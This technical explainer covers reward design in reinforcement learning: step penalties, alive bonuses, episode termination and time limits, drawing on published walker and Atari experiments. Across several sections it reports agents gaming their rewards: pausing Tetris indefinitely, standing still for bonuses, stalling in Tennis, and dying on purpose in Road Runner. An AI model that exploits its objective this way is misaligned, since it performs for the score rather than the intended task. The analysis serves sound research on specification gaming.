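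Lowering the step cost weakens the pressure to finish quickly. With a step cost of 1, a ten-step detour on the way to the goal lowers the agent's value by 6.4. With a step cost of 0.1, the loss is only 1.2, about half of which comes from discounting the goal reward. An agent with noisy value estimates may not learn to avoid the detour. Multiplying the goal reward and the crash penalty by ten and keeping the step cost the same would have the same effect, since only the ratios between the rewards matter.

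Designers often don't know in advance how long an episode will last, so it can be easier to choose the total time penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* sets the step penalty to a chosen constant divided by the maximum number of steps in an episode. Doubling the time limit then halves the step penalty and leaves the total over a full episode unchanged.

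The robot receives the same failure penalty for coming too close to an obstacle as for running out of time. Without discounting, a robot that can't reach the goal would therefore do better to fail early and avoid further step penalties. Discounting favours delaying the failure penalty. Ignoring the separate reward for progress, waiting is better than failing at once if the failure penalty exceeds the step penalty divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps, this threshold is a fifth of the undiscounted step penalties for a full episode.

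### Preventing the ending

A crash spares an agent further step penalties only if it ends the episode. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* therefore lets the arm pass through the pillars, which have no physical body in the simulation, and penalizes it by 0.2 for every step inside one. The episode and its time penalties continue. But the arm can take a shortcut through a pillar if the time penalties it avoids outweigh the penalties for being inside, which a physical pillar wouldn't allow.

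On a physical robot, a second controller could prevent many early terminations. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated legged robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot strays too far from an upright pose. A fall still ends the episode, but the method reduced training falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots, compared with a standard learning algorithm. These figures cover falls of every kind, so they don't measure how well the method would work against a reward that favours falling.

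The method requires a recovery controller that already works. It also complicates learning, because some of the recorded actions come from that controller rather than the agent's policy. Daneshmand and colleagues correct for this by using the return of the whole episode but updating the policy only for steps on which the agent acted.

### Flooring the reward at zero

In legged-robot training, designers sometimes set any negative total reward for a step to zero. A walking robot's reward often combines a positive term for moving at the commanded speed with penalties for energy use or jerky movement. Early in training, the penalties can outweigh the positive term on almost every step. If the speed term is 0.5 and the penalties add up to 0.8, the total is −0.3, and the robot can stop the losses by falling, which ends the episode. With the total raised to 0, the robot receives the same reward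 as after a fall, so no policy can gain by falling, provided the fall itself brings no positive reward. A bonus for staying upright has a similar effect, and without one simulated walkers may learn to throw themselves forward and fall.

But the floor discards information. Totals of −0.1 and −5 both become zero, so a robot whose total is already negative can move more violently without further penalty. Early in training, the robot may receive zero on nearly every step, so it gets little indication of which movements are better. Any penalty for falling has to be added after the floor is applied, or the floor may remove it.

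Flooring can also change which policy is best even when episodes never end. Suppose one gait alternates between rewards of 1 and −1 and another earns a steady 0.1. Over two steps, the steady gait is better because it earns 0.2 and the alternating gait earns 0. After flooring, the alternating gait is better because it earns 1 and the steady gait still earns 0.2. The floor has removed the penalty for the alternating gait's bad steps.

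Flooring rewards at zero doesn't help in a task whose only reward before the goal is a step penalty. Every −1 would become 0, and only the discount on the goal reward would give the agent a reason to finish quickly.

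## Alive bonuses and agents that only stay upright

To keep simulated walkers from learning to fall, designers often add an alive bonus, a constant positive reward for every step on which the walker has not fallen. Unlike setting negative rewards to zero, the bonus preserves the difference between a slightly bad step and a very bad one, but it can leave the agent with little reason to walk.

### The reward for a simulated walker

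Many researchers test learning algorithms on simulated bodies that run in the physics engine MuJoCo and come with the Gymnasium library. Hopper is a torso on a single leg, Walker2D has two legs and moves in a vertical plane, and Humanoid is a three-dimensional figure with arms. At each step the agent sets the torque at every joint and receives

reward = alive bonus + forward reward − control cost.

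The forward reward is a weight times the body's forward speed in metres per second, so it is negative when the body moves backwards. The control cost is a weight times the sum of the squared torques. Humanoid also receives a small penalty for strong contact forces.

The table uses the default settings from the *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Humanoid* pages of the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium documentation. The highest control cost is the cost when every joint is at its torque limit. The last two columns ignore control and contact costs.

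| Body | Alive bonus per step | Forward reward at 1 m/s | Highest control cost per step | Return for standing still for 1,000 steps | Steps a 1 m/s gait must last to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.272 | 5,000 | 800 |

An episode ends when the body falls or after 1,000 steps, whichever comes first. Hopper counts as fallen when its torso drops to 0.7 metres or leans by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Walker2D can lean by up to 1 radian, about 57 degrees, but its torso has to stay between 0.8 and 2 metres high. Humanoid can lean at any angle as long as its torso stays between 1 and 2 metres high.

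Before version 5, the code also gave the bonus on steps where the body had already fallen. An episode that ends at the fall has only one such step, so the correction removes a single bonus.

### Why standing still is a local optimum

A policy is a local optimum if small changes to it lower the return, even though a very different policy would do better. A Hopper agent can collect a return of 1,000 by standing still. The documentation lists a reward threshold of 3,800, which requires an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second. But an agent that stands still usually has to go through clumsy movements before it learns to hop, and most of those end in a fall. An agent that moves at 1 metre per second and falls after 100 steps collects only 200.

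Discounting makes an early fall less costly. Let b be the alive bonus, u the forward reward per step and p the probability of falling on each step. Standing still forever is worth b/(1 − γ). If the agent receives its full reward on the step in which it falls, moving is worth (b + u)/(1 − γ + γp). Moving is therefore better when

p < (u/b) × (1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.99, a Hopper moving at 1 metre per second does better than one standing still if it falls less than once in 99 steps. At the same speed, Humanoid has to fall less than once in 396 steps. Raising Hopper's bonus to 5 would tighten its limit to one fall in 495 steps, so a larger bonus requires a steadier gait for walking to do better than standing still. Without a bonus, any forward movement is better than standing still, even a lunge that ends in a fall.

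If the agent can learn to walk without falling, walking is the best policy whatever the size of the alive bonus. An agent that stands still has then failed to learn the best policy, and more exploration may fix this. On rough ground, where even a skilled walker sometimes falls, a large bonus can make standing still the best policy.

### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the alive bonus for a Walker2D in the PyBullet physics simulator. The rest of the reward was forward speed, with penalties for control effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. They trained agents with bonuses of 0, 1 (PyBullet's default) and 5, using the same ten random seeds for each. They used TD3, which trains one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate the value of those actions. They left the bonus out of the test scores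 so that a larger bonus couldn't raise the score by itself.

Agents with an alive bonus of 1 did far better than the others. Without a bonus, agents found it too hard to discover a basic walking gait and settled on falling forward. With a bonus of 5, they learned to balance but never took a step.

Reda and colleagues tested agents on the reward without a bonus, but agents trained on that same reward did worse than agents trained with a bonus. The bonus probably helped by keeping the walker upright long enough to discover walking, since it did not describe the task any better.

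In MuJoCo's Walker2D, an agent without an alive bonus earns more by falling forward than by standing still. The torso starts 1.25 metres above the ground. If the body tips over like a stiff pole, the torso moves almost a metre forward before it drops to 0.8 metres and the episode ends. The agent is rewarded for forward velocity at every 0.008-second step, so a metre of progress earns 125 in total and the fall earns about 120. Standing still earns nothing without a bonus, but 5,000 over a full episode with a bonus of 5 per step. The figures for PyBullet's walker may differ, but the same comparison applies.

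The experiment used one body, one algorithm and three bonus values. Reda and colleagues present the results as learning curves and warn that other algorithms may respond differently. Their agents stopped walking at some bonus between 1 and 5, but the experiment doesn't show the exact value.

Reda and colleagues also found that agents got stuck standing still more easily when they chose a target angle for each joint instead of a torque. A simple controller then calculated the torques that moved the joints towards their targets. A constant set of targets can hold the body upright, so the network can collect the bonus by producing the same output whatever its sensors measure. The problem was most severe for Walker2D.

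One remedy was to change the starting positions and leave the alive bonus unchanged. For the first 180,000 steps, Walker2D started with its joints at random angles, within limits set at 30% of their normal values. Training then continued from the usual start, which is nearly the same every time. A fixed set of targets is less likely to keep the body upright when it starts in an awkward position.

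### Training without the bonus

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) encountered the same problem with a much simpler learning method. Their policy is a single matrix that converts sensor readings into torques. The program adds a random change to the matrix and runs an episode, then subtracts the same change and runs another. After trying many changes, it moves the matrix towards the versions that collected more reward. With the standard rewards, this method found policies that made the bodies stand still for a thousand steps.

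Augmented random search is probably more likely than TD3 to get stuck standing still, because it compares undiscounted returns from whole episodes. Suppose Humanoid has learned to stand still, and a random change makes it move a metre forward and fall at step 300 of 1,000. It gains about 83 in forward reward but loses 3,500 in alive bonuses. Mania and colleagues suggest that designers included the bonus to help agents that choose their actions partly at random and so never stop moving. The policies trained by augmented random search are deterministic, so they can hold a pose indefinitely.

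Mania and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting the bonus from the rewards during training, while keeping it for the final evaluation. On Humanoid, their policies reached average rewards of over 11,500, the highest published at the time. With the weights in the table, that is a speed of more than 5 metres per second. They couldn't train Humanoid until they also rescaled each sensor reading using its running mean and standard deviation.

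The method needed fewer training episodes than its competitors on some bodies but not on others. Hopper reached its reward threshold after an average of 1,973 episodes, compared with 8,640 for the best competing method. Humanoid took 142,600, compared with about 130,000. These averages come from three random seeds, with settings chosen to give the best result on each task.

The alive bonus also made some earlier measures of success misleading. One group used a return of 2,500 as the threshold for Humanoid, which is half of what the agent collects by standing still. Another used 5,280, which requires moving forward only about 3.4 metres in a fifteen-second episode. Mania and colleagues used 6,000, or about 12 metres. Even that threshold doesn't guarantee a sensible gait, and some of their Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. Recht (2018) wrote that even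 the best model, with a reward of 11,600, had "a very goofy gait that might not work in reality".

Reda and colleagues concluded that Walker2D needs a bonus, whereas Mania and colleagues trained it without one. When Mania and colleagues repeated their training with 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on the other bodies but only 20% of the time on Walker2D, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Without a bonus, the return mostly measures the distance covered before a fall, so falling after two metres scores about twice as much as falling after one. This lets the agent progress gradually from falling to walking. It is unclear why TD3 didn't progress in the same way, and the two experiments differ in both algorithm and simulator.

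### Rewards with a built-in bonus

A reward can include an alive bonus without a separate term for it. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier reward for simulated walking that depends on a target speed. At or above the target the agent receives 1 per step, and below it the agent receives exp(−(v − v*)²), where v is its speed and v* the target. If the target is 1.2 metres per second, an agent that stands still receives exp(−1.44) per step, or about 24% of the maximum.

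Some newer controllers also train on recorded human movement. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains humanoid robots both to follow speed and direction commands and to reproduce recorded human walking. A robot that stands still when commanded to walk does badly at both tasks. But a designer who wants a robot to discover its own gait without human recordings still has to keep it from learning to stand still.

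Milosevic and colleagues train simulated humanoids with muscles in this way, using the reward

r = 1 − effort,

where effort is zero when the muscles are inactive and 1 at their highest activation. This reward contains an alive bonus of 1 and no forward reward. With γ = 0.99, a body that could stand still with almost no effort would have a value of nearly 100, and one that walked with an effort of 0.2 would have a value of 80. Standing still would then be the best policy.

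The incentive to walk comes from limits on the movement. At each step, the program calculates a continuation probability α, which equals 1 while the body stays within the limits and falls when the body breaks them, for example by moving too slowly or hitting the ground with more than 1.3 times its weight. It then multiplies both the step's reward and the discount factor by α. On average, this has the same effect on the return as ending the episode with probability 1 − α, but the simulation continues.

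The minimum speed is 1.085 metres per second. Under the final settings, a body that stands still has α = exp(−0.2) = 0.819, so the value of standing still forever is

0.819/(1 − 0.99 × 0.819) ≈ 4.3.

A walker that stays within every limit and uses an effort of 0.2 still has a value of 80, so walking is now much better.

Milosevic and colleagues define the survival probability P as the chance that this imagined process is still running at a random moment, with earlier moments more likely than later ones. The number of steps T in the offset formula, c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), is now random, and P is the average of 1 − γ^T. Adding c to every reward therefore raises the return, scaled by 1 − γ, by exactly cP. If γ is 0.99 and α is always 0.99, meaning a 1% chance of ending at each step, P is about 0.50, so the offset contributes roughly half as much as it would if the process never ended.

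With r = 1 − effort, the offset is 1 and the agent maximises P minus its discounted effort. Milosevic and colleagues tested whether this built-in bonus was large enough on a humanoid with 22 muscles. They trained one set of agents on the full reward and another on survival alone, using three random seeds each. The table gives averages over the last 5 million training steps.

| Measure | Reward of 1 − effort | Survival alone |
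|---|---|---|
| Estimated survival probability | 0.691 ± 0.007 | 0.683 ± 0.014 |
| Task reward | 0.822 ± 0.006 | 0.794 ± 0.003 |
| Average violation of the limits per step | 0.0816 ± 0.0111 | 0.1114 ± 0.0073 |
| Episode length, out of 1,000 steps | 922.4 ± 12.2 | 935.0 ± 19.4 |

Optimising survival alone didn't increase the survival probability, so the constant 1 in the reward already seems to provide enough incentive to survive. The difference between 0.691 and 0.683 is within the variation between runs. An agent that optimised survival perfectly would survive at least as often as any other, so the survival-only agent's slightly lower figure must come from chance or imperfect learning. Milosevic and colleagues caution that they tested only one body and didn't show that either agent reached the highest possible survival.

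The result also gives little information about how often the humanoids fell, because "survival" here depends on the limits, and a body can break a limit without falling. Episode length measures falling more directly, and the agents trained for survival alone did slightly better on it, although the difference is again within the variation between runs.

### What ending the episode adds

An alive bonus doesn't require early termination. In Gymnasium, a designer can let the episode continue after a fall and withhold the bonus until the body is upright again. With γ = 0.99, a Hopper that took 100 steps to get up would lose about 63 in discounted bonuses. If the fall ended the episode, it would lose all its future bonuses, worth 100, and any later forward reward, including what it could have earned by dragging itself along the ground.

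The loss from termination grows as the agent improves, so the designer doesn't have to adjust a separate penalty. With γ = 0.99, a Hopper that expects only the bonus of 1 per step loses about 100 in discounted return when it falls, and one that expects 3.8 per step loses about 380. However, an untrained agent with no bonus and no forward speed expects no future reward, so termination gives it no reason to avoid falling.

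Early termination also keeps useless data out of training. Suppose an untrained walker falls after 50 steps and can't get up. In a 1,000-step episode without termination, it spends the other 950 steps lying on the ground. Ending the episode at each fall would fit twenty attempts at walking into the same 1,000 steps. Reda and colleagues give varied experience as the reason for limiting episode length.

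The disadvantage of ending the episode at a fall is that the agent never practises getting up. A designer also has to decide what counts as a fall, and a strict definition can rule out useful movements. Hopper's episode ends when the robot leans by about 11 degrees, even if it could have recovered.

Milosevic and colleagues lower a walker's expected return when it breaks a limit, but they let the simulation continue so the program can learn from what happens next. For example, a walker that is moving too slowly can speed up within the same episode.

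## Pausing, stalling and deliberate deaths in video games

A simulated walker can collect an alive bonus by standing still, and in many video games a player can likewise protect its score by doing nothing, because only losing would lower it. The best-known example is a program that the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo Entertainment System games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, the program paused the game and left it paused.

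### How the Nintendo program worked

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the program's two parts. The first part infers what counts as progress. The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games usually keep facts such as the score, the level and the player's position at fixed places in it. Murphy recorded himself playing each game briefly, and the program looked for bytes that went up during the recording.

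A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. When Mario goes from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the world number rises but the level number falls. The program therefore builds ordered lists of bytes and compares them in dictionary order, so a later byte matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. Lists that rose more between the start and end of the recording get a larger weight. The program ignores the picture and the sound.

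The second part searches for button presses that make these lists rise. It runs the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore the state of a game. The program keeps 40 candidate sequences of button presses, each 50 to 800 frames long, assembled from ten-frame snippets of Murphy's play. It tries different ten-frame openings, follows each with the candidate sequences, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start. It then commits to the best opening and repeats the search.

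The program uses search rather than reinforcement learning. It doesn't train over many episodes or estimate the value of states, and it couldn't play without the emulator's saved states. Like a reinforcement learning agent, though, it picks whichever option scores best, including options the designer did not anticipate.

The program could pause the game because Murphy had pressed the Start button to get through the menus, so the button was in the snippets. It played Tetris badly and never completed a line. Murphy suspects that it dropped pieces carelessly because each one brings a few points. He credits it with one clever act, "pausing the game right before the next piece causes the game to be over".

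The program also paused the game Bubble Bobble. In one dangerous situation, it stayed paused for about a thousand frames while it rejected candidate moves. When it found a good one, it resumed and killed three monsters. According to Murphy, the program probably treats a paused game as modest progress because some bytes in memory, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep rising.

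The scoring rule also makes pausing more likely. When the program chooses its next ten frames, it counts only the futures in which the lists rise and ignores those in which they fall. A tiny gain from the music byte can therefore outscore a set of futures that all end in defeat. Murphy gives the music explanation for Bubble Bobble and not for Tetris, but he used the same program and settings for both.

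### When pausing is the best move

If a reinforcement learning agent can pause a game forever and gets zero reward while paused, pausing has a return of zero, the same as a terminal state. Pausing is therefore the best choice if every other option has a negative expected return, but not if any has a positive one.

Suppose a player receives 1 point for each piece it places safely and loses L points if the game ends in defeat. If the next piece ends the game with probability p, placing it and then pausing is worth

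(1 − p) − p·L,

which is positive when p is below 1/(1 + L). With a penalty of 50, the player should pause once the risk exceeds about 2%. With a penalty of 1, it should play on until the risk reaches 50%. With no penalty it never does better by pausing, since even a piece that will probably end the game might bring a point.

This rule assumes that the risk can only grow as the pile gets higher. A player who can reduce the risk by clearing lines may do better to accept a bad bet now in return for safer points later. The score in Tetris has no penalty for losing, so an agent that learned from the score alone would have no reason to pause.

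If nothing changes during a pause, an agent that prefers to pause now will also prefer to pause at the next step. Murphy's program resumed Bubble Bobble only because it had drawn new candidate sequences during the pause. A step penalty would discourage endless pausing, but it would also make losing quickly more attractive.

### Refusing to play in Atari games

The same incentive exists in the Atari game Tennis, where every lost point lowers the score by 1. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced software that turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement learning tasks, usually with the change in score as the reward. They noticed that an agent could play Tennis indefinitely by never serving, so they let users end an episode after a fixed number of frames. Their own experiments used a limit of 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. The limit prevents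 endless games but doesn't discourage stalling, because an agent that stalls until the limit keeps its score.

Their results include three games in which doing nothing did better than any of the five learning agents they tested.

| Game | Random play | Doing nothing | Five learning agents | Search with saved game states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −24.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 to −0.1 | 2.8 |
| Double Dunk | −15.6 | 0.0 | −23.2 to −13.1 | 24.0 |
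| Journey Escape | −18,201.7 | 0.0 | −14,730.7 to −8,441.0 | 7,683.3 |

The last column gives the scores of a planning program that, like Murphy's, could try out moves in the emulator before making them. Its positive scores show that refusing to play was not the best possible policy in any of the three games, only better than what the learning agents could achieve by playing.

In Tennis, the learning agents scored almost zero, while random play lost every point. Bellemare and colleagues explain that an agent needs fairly elaborate behaviour to win a point but can avoid losing one with simple behaviour. In the other two games the agents did not learn to refuse to start play, and they scored far worse than if they had done nothing. Refusing may be harder there because a few stray button presses start play. A test player that repeated one action 95% of the time and otherwise pressed buttons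 at random scored −0.3 in Tennis but −20.3 in Double Dunk.

Harb and Precup (2017), in *Investigating Recurrence and Eligibility Traces in Deep Q-Networks*, trained an agent to play Tennis using DQN, an algorithm in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from the last four frames. The agent's scores fluctuated between −24 and 0 during training. It had learned to hit the ball back and forth with its opponent until the timer ran out, so its final score depended on how many points it lost before it began doing this.

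Each contested point is worth +1 or −1, so a player who wins a fraction w of them earns 2w − 1 per point on average. An agent that wins fewer than half does better by keeping the rally going, which earns 0. The best possible score is 24, so the endless rally is only a local optimum, like the walker's standing still. Harb and Precup suspect that DQN rarely becomes good enough at winning points to escape it because the reward for a good shot arrives only after the ball has passed the opponent, and the agent seldom receives such a reward.

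Networks with a memory of earlier frames did learn to stop delaying. Depending on the settings, they took between 13 and 62 rounds of training to reach a score of 20, although one never rose above zero at a higher learning rate. Another twice went back to delaying after learning to beat the opponent. Harb and Precup write that the other DQN variants published by then also tended to get stuck delaying.

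### Delaying a penalty

Discounting can also make an agent stall to put off a penalty, as with the navigating robot that had a reason to delay failing. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that, conversely, discounting discourages agents from waiting to score points.

In the Atari game Skiing, the player has to reach the bottom of a slope quickly. Each step brings a small negative reward for elapsed time, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty at the finish. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) reports that with a small discount factor the agent prefers to take longer, because this delays the final penalty.

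If the agent acts 15 times a second, a common setting, a missed gate carries the same penalty as 75 steps. With γ = 0.99, the robot's threshold for delaying was 100 step penalties, so a skier who has missed two gates does better to delay. With γ = 0.999, delaying is better only after 14 missed gates. The paper's agent, which could learn with a larger discount factor, reached the highest score known for the game at the time.

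In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025), an agent in a tennis simulation learned to stall by avoiding all risk and playing defensive shots until the episode reached its 750-step limit. The designers added a penalty for unfinished matches, raised the step penalty, rewarded the agent for trying to win points and changed the rally probabilities. They also began to decide the winner at the limit by sets, then games, then points. This last rule gives a trailing agent a reason to attack, but a leading agent could still gain by running out the clock if the penalty for an unfinished match were too small. The designers describe these changes as a single solution, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

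A different time limit wouldn't have helped the Atari agents. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for a 30-minute limit, partly so that agents have to score quickly, but an agent that keeps a rally going has the same score after five minutes as after thirty.

### Deliberate deaths in Road Runner

Some agents lose lives on purpose to gain points. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. The player can easily survive Level 1 by running away. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit, already known from earlier work, in which an agent learns to get itself killed on Level 1 at a precise moment. The game then sends it back to repeat part of the level, where it earns more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Dying can earn the agent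 more points even if it expects no loss on Level 2.

As an invented example, suppose the part of Level 1 that the agent can repeat is worth 1,000 points, the agent has three lives, and it earns 300 points on Level 2 before losing a life there. If it goes on to Level 2 immediately, it collects 1,000 + 3 × 300 = 1,900 points. If it dies twice on Level 1 and goes on with its last life, it collects 3 × 1,000 + 300 = 3,300. The exploit lowers the score once the agent can earn more than 1,000 points per life on Level 2. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck.

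The agent still avoids the end of the episode, as one would expect with positive rewards. Its deliberate deaths return it to a place where it can earn more, but it has no reason to lose its last life, because that would cut off all further reward.

Murphy's program also wasted lives at the start of Bubble Bobble. He explains that in games where the player returns quickly after dying, death looks like a fast way to move to the corner of the screen.

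### Treating each lost life as the end

During training, many designers treat the loss of any life like the loss of the last one. When Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN in 2015, they counted every lost life as a terminal state in training but tested the agent on whole games. The game continues with the next life, and only the terminal flag d in the learning target changes, so the value of the fatal step excludes everything the remaining lives could earn. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that this choice is essential for matching DQN's performance, although the original paper gives little detail about it.

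Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, each life lasts 200 steps, and γ is 0.99. The agent's value at the start of a life is 86.6 with one life left, 98.2 with two and 99.8 with three, because discounting shrinks the rewards from later lives. An agent that throws away the first of its three lives loses only about 1.6, which is easy to miss among noisy estimates. If the episode ends whenever a life is lost, the agent loses 86.6 instead. Machado and colleagues write that agents that train until the game is over often have difficulty learning the significance of losing a life.

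The rule also removes the Road Runner exploit. The learning target ignores the points from repeating Level 1 because they come after the death, so in the example the agent does better by continuing and earning its 300 points.

But the agent may then value its lives too highly. Suppose a move brings 20 extra points but has a 50% chance of losing the agent its first life. Over the whole game, the expected loss is about 0.8, so the move is worthwhile. With termination at each lost life, the expected loss appears to be 43.3, so the agent avoids the move. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) warns that an agent whose game ends with its first lost life may learn only to avoid dying, not to accumulate rewards.

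*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* defends treating a lost life as the end of an episode, because human players know at once that losing a life is bad. It finds it hard to imagine a game in which the best policy would be to lose one, but Road Runner is such a game for a player who hasn't mastered Level 2. The paper also raises two objections to the rule. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, each new life begins with the wall as the last life left it, so an agent that has played well starts its next episode with fewer bricks to hit. And a signal as clear as a lost life is often missing outside simple games, for instance on a real robot.

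*Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for reinforcement learning research, shows that the rule improves scores in some of the simpler games. It also cites earlier work in which the rule made results worse in other games because the agent couldn't learn the true consequences of losing a life. The framework turns the rule off by default.

Machado and colleagues, who released a new version of the Arcade Learning Environment, recommend that training episodes end only when the game is over. They doubt that the lives signal is useful and want agents to rely on as little game-specific information as possible. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* takes the same position.

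### Intrinsic fear

A designer can also penalize lost lives without treating each one as the end of the game. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) adds a second neural network to DQN, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. In the Atari games, every lost life counts as a catastrophe. The program stores the states just before each lost life separately from earlier states, and trains the fear model on equal numbers of each. It then subtracts λF(s′) from the usual learning target, where F(s′) is the fear model's estimate for the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

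Lipton and colleagues tried to keep agents from forgetting how to avoid death. An agent that has learned to avoid death stops producing records of it. As old records drop out of training, the network forgets to avoid dangerous states and the agent begins to die again. In their simplest test, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. DQN soon learned to stop before the edge, but with more training it began to walk right in every state and fell. Agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The method keeps every dangerous state it stores, which is practical because deaths are rare.

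They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a dangerous state with probability at most ε, an agent that learns the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε in average reward per step. With the fear factor λ = 0.5 that they used for Atari games and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. For the player on the hill they set λ to 40, so the same ε gives a limit of 0.8, which is a weak guarantee when the highest possible reward is 1.

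In Asteroids, the agent with the fear model scored higher than DQN and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the agent learned to cross, although a penalty for danger might have taught it to stay at the kerb, the equivalent of pausing. DQN, which explored at random, scored nothing in the few thousand episodes of the test.

In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agent scored higher than DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have had a strong incentive to trade lives for points. If the fear model had predicted death with certainty at all five steps before it, the penalties would have totaled about 2.5, which equals the reward for two or three fish if every gain in score counts as 1, as it does in DQN.

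## Time limits and human interventions that the learner treats as death

Designers who end a training episode at each lost life deliberately hide the later lives from the agent, but many programs hide later rewards by accident. Software usually resets a simulated walker after a fixed number of steps, and a person may stop a robot that is behaving badly. In both cases the agent could have gone on earning rewards. If the code still sets the termination flag d to 1, the term γV(s′) disappears from the learning target, and the agent learns as if it had died.

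### How a time limit biases the estimates

Suppose a walker earns 1 per step and never falls. With γ = 0.99, its true value is 100 at every step. Suppose also that its sensor readings are much the same early and late in an episode, and that the software resets it after 1,000 steps. The target is then 1 + 0.99V on 999 steps out of 1,000 and only 1 on the last. The estimate settles at

V = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999),

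or about 91. With a limit of 300 steps it settles at about 75, and with 50 steps at about 34.

If the reward were −1 per step, the same estimates would be −91, −75 and −34. The error always moves the estimate towards zero, because zero replaces the missing rewards. Kobayashi notes that terminations in general tend to make an agent with positive rewards avoid the state where the episode ended, and an agent with negative rewards return to it.

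Cut-offs can change the agent's choices because they don't fall evenly across states. An equal error in every state would have no such effect. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps. From its records, that state appears to end the episode with probability 1/T. If the agent always leaves that state immediately, the probability appears to be zero. The apparent risk of a state therefore depends on the agent's behaviour and changes as the agent learns.

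The error can also grow as the agent improves, because a skilled walker reaches a limit of 1,000 steps in most episodes, while one that falls after 100 steps never does. Pardo and colleagues trained simulated bodies with PPO, an algorithm that uses a network's value estimates to decide which actions to make more likely. On Walker2D and Humanoid, standard PPO at first kept up with a version that handled the limit correctly, but later stopped improving.

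### Time limits that belong to the task

The correct value at the time limit depends on the task. If the robot has to travel as far as possible in a fixed time, nothing after the limit matters, so the value there should be zero. But the same position is then worth less near the end, so the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues add it to the sensor readings and call the result a time-aware agent.

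Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump to the second, which earns a reward of 1. The agent can't leave the second state and loses 1 per step there. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't tell the time can't follow this plan, and if the time limit is three or more steps and rewards aren't discounted, it does best never to jump.

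In another example, a car waits in a queue before an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. The only reward is for reaching the exit. With one place to go and one step left, the car should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first, because waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, while overtaking twice succeeds 88% of the time. Time-aware PPO learned to adjust its risks to the time left, while standard PPO learned worse strategies that varied with the random seed.

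Time-aware agents performed better overall on 19 simulated control tasks, each run with ten random seeds. The difference was larger without discounting, where standard PPO often became unstable. In one case, standard PPO learned to keep Hopper standing still and collect the alive bonus. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. The episode ended before the resulting fall could reduce its reward.

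### Time limits that only help training

Often the time limit isn't part of the task. Designers reset a robot regularly so that it sees more varied situations, but they want a gait that continues indefinitely. In such cases, Pardo and colleagues use the ordinary target r + γV(s′) on the last step, as if the episode had continued, and call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

They compare the approaches in a small grid. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives −1, staying still gives 0, and an episode lasts at most three steps. The standard agent isn't given the time and omits γV(s′) from its target on the last step, which is about one update in three. Its estimate for a square that isn't next to a goal is therefore −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 times the best neighbouring estimate. The table shows the values from this formula and the two correct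 ones for squares near the 50-point goal, ignoring the smaller goal.

| Moves to the goal | Time-aware agent with three steps left | Standard agent | Agent that bootstraps at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

The standard agent's estimates are wrong whether or not the task has a time limit. Four moves from the goal, it estimates a return of 12 although it can't get there in three steps, so it sets off and loses 3 points. The time-aware agent stays where it is. The agent that bootstraps learns what the goal would be worth without a time limit. It would pass up a 20-point goal right beside it for a 50-point goal up to 23 moves away, although no training episode lasted more than three steps.

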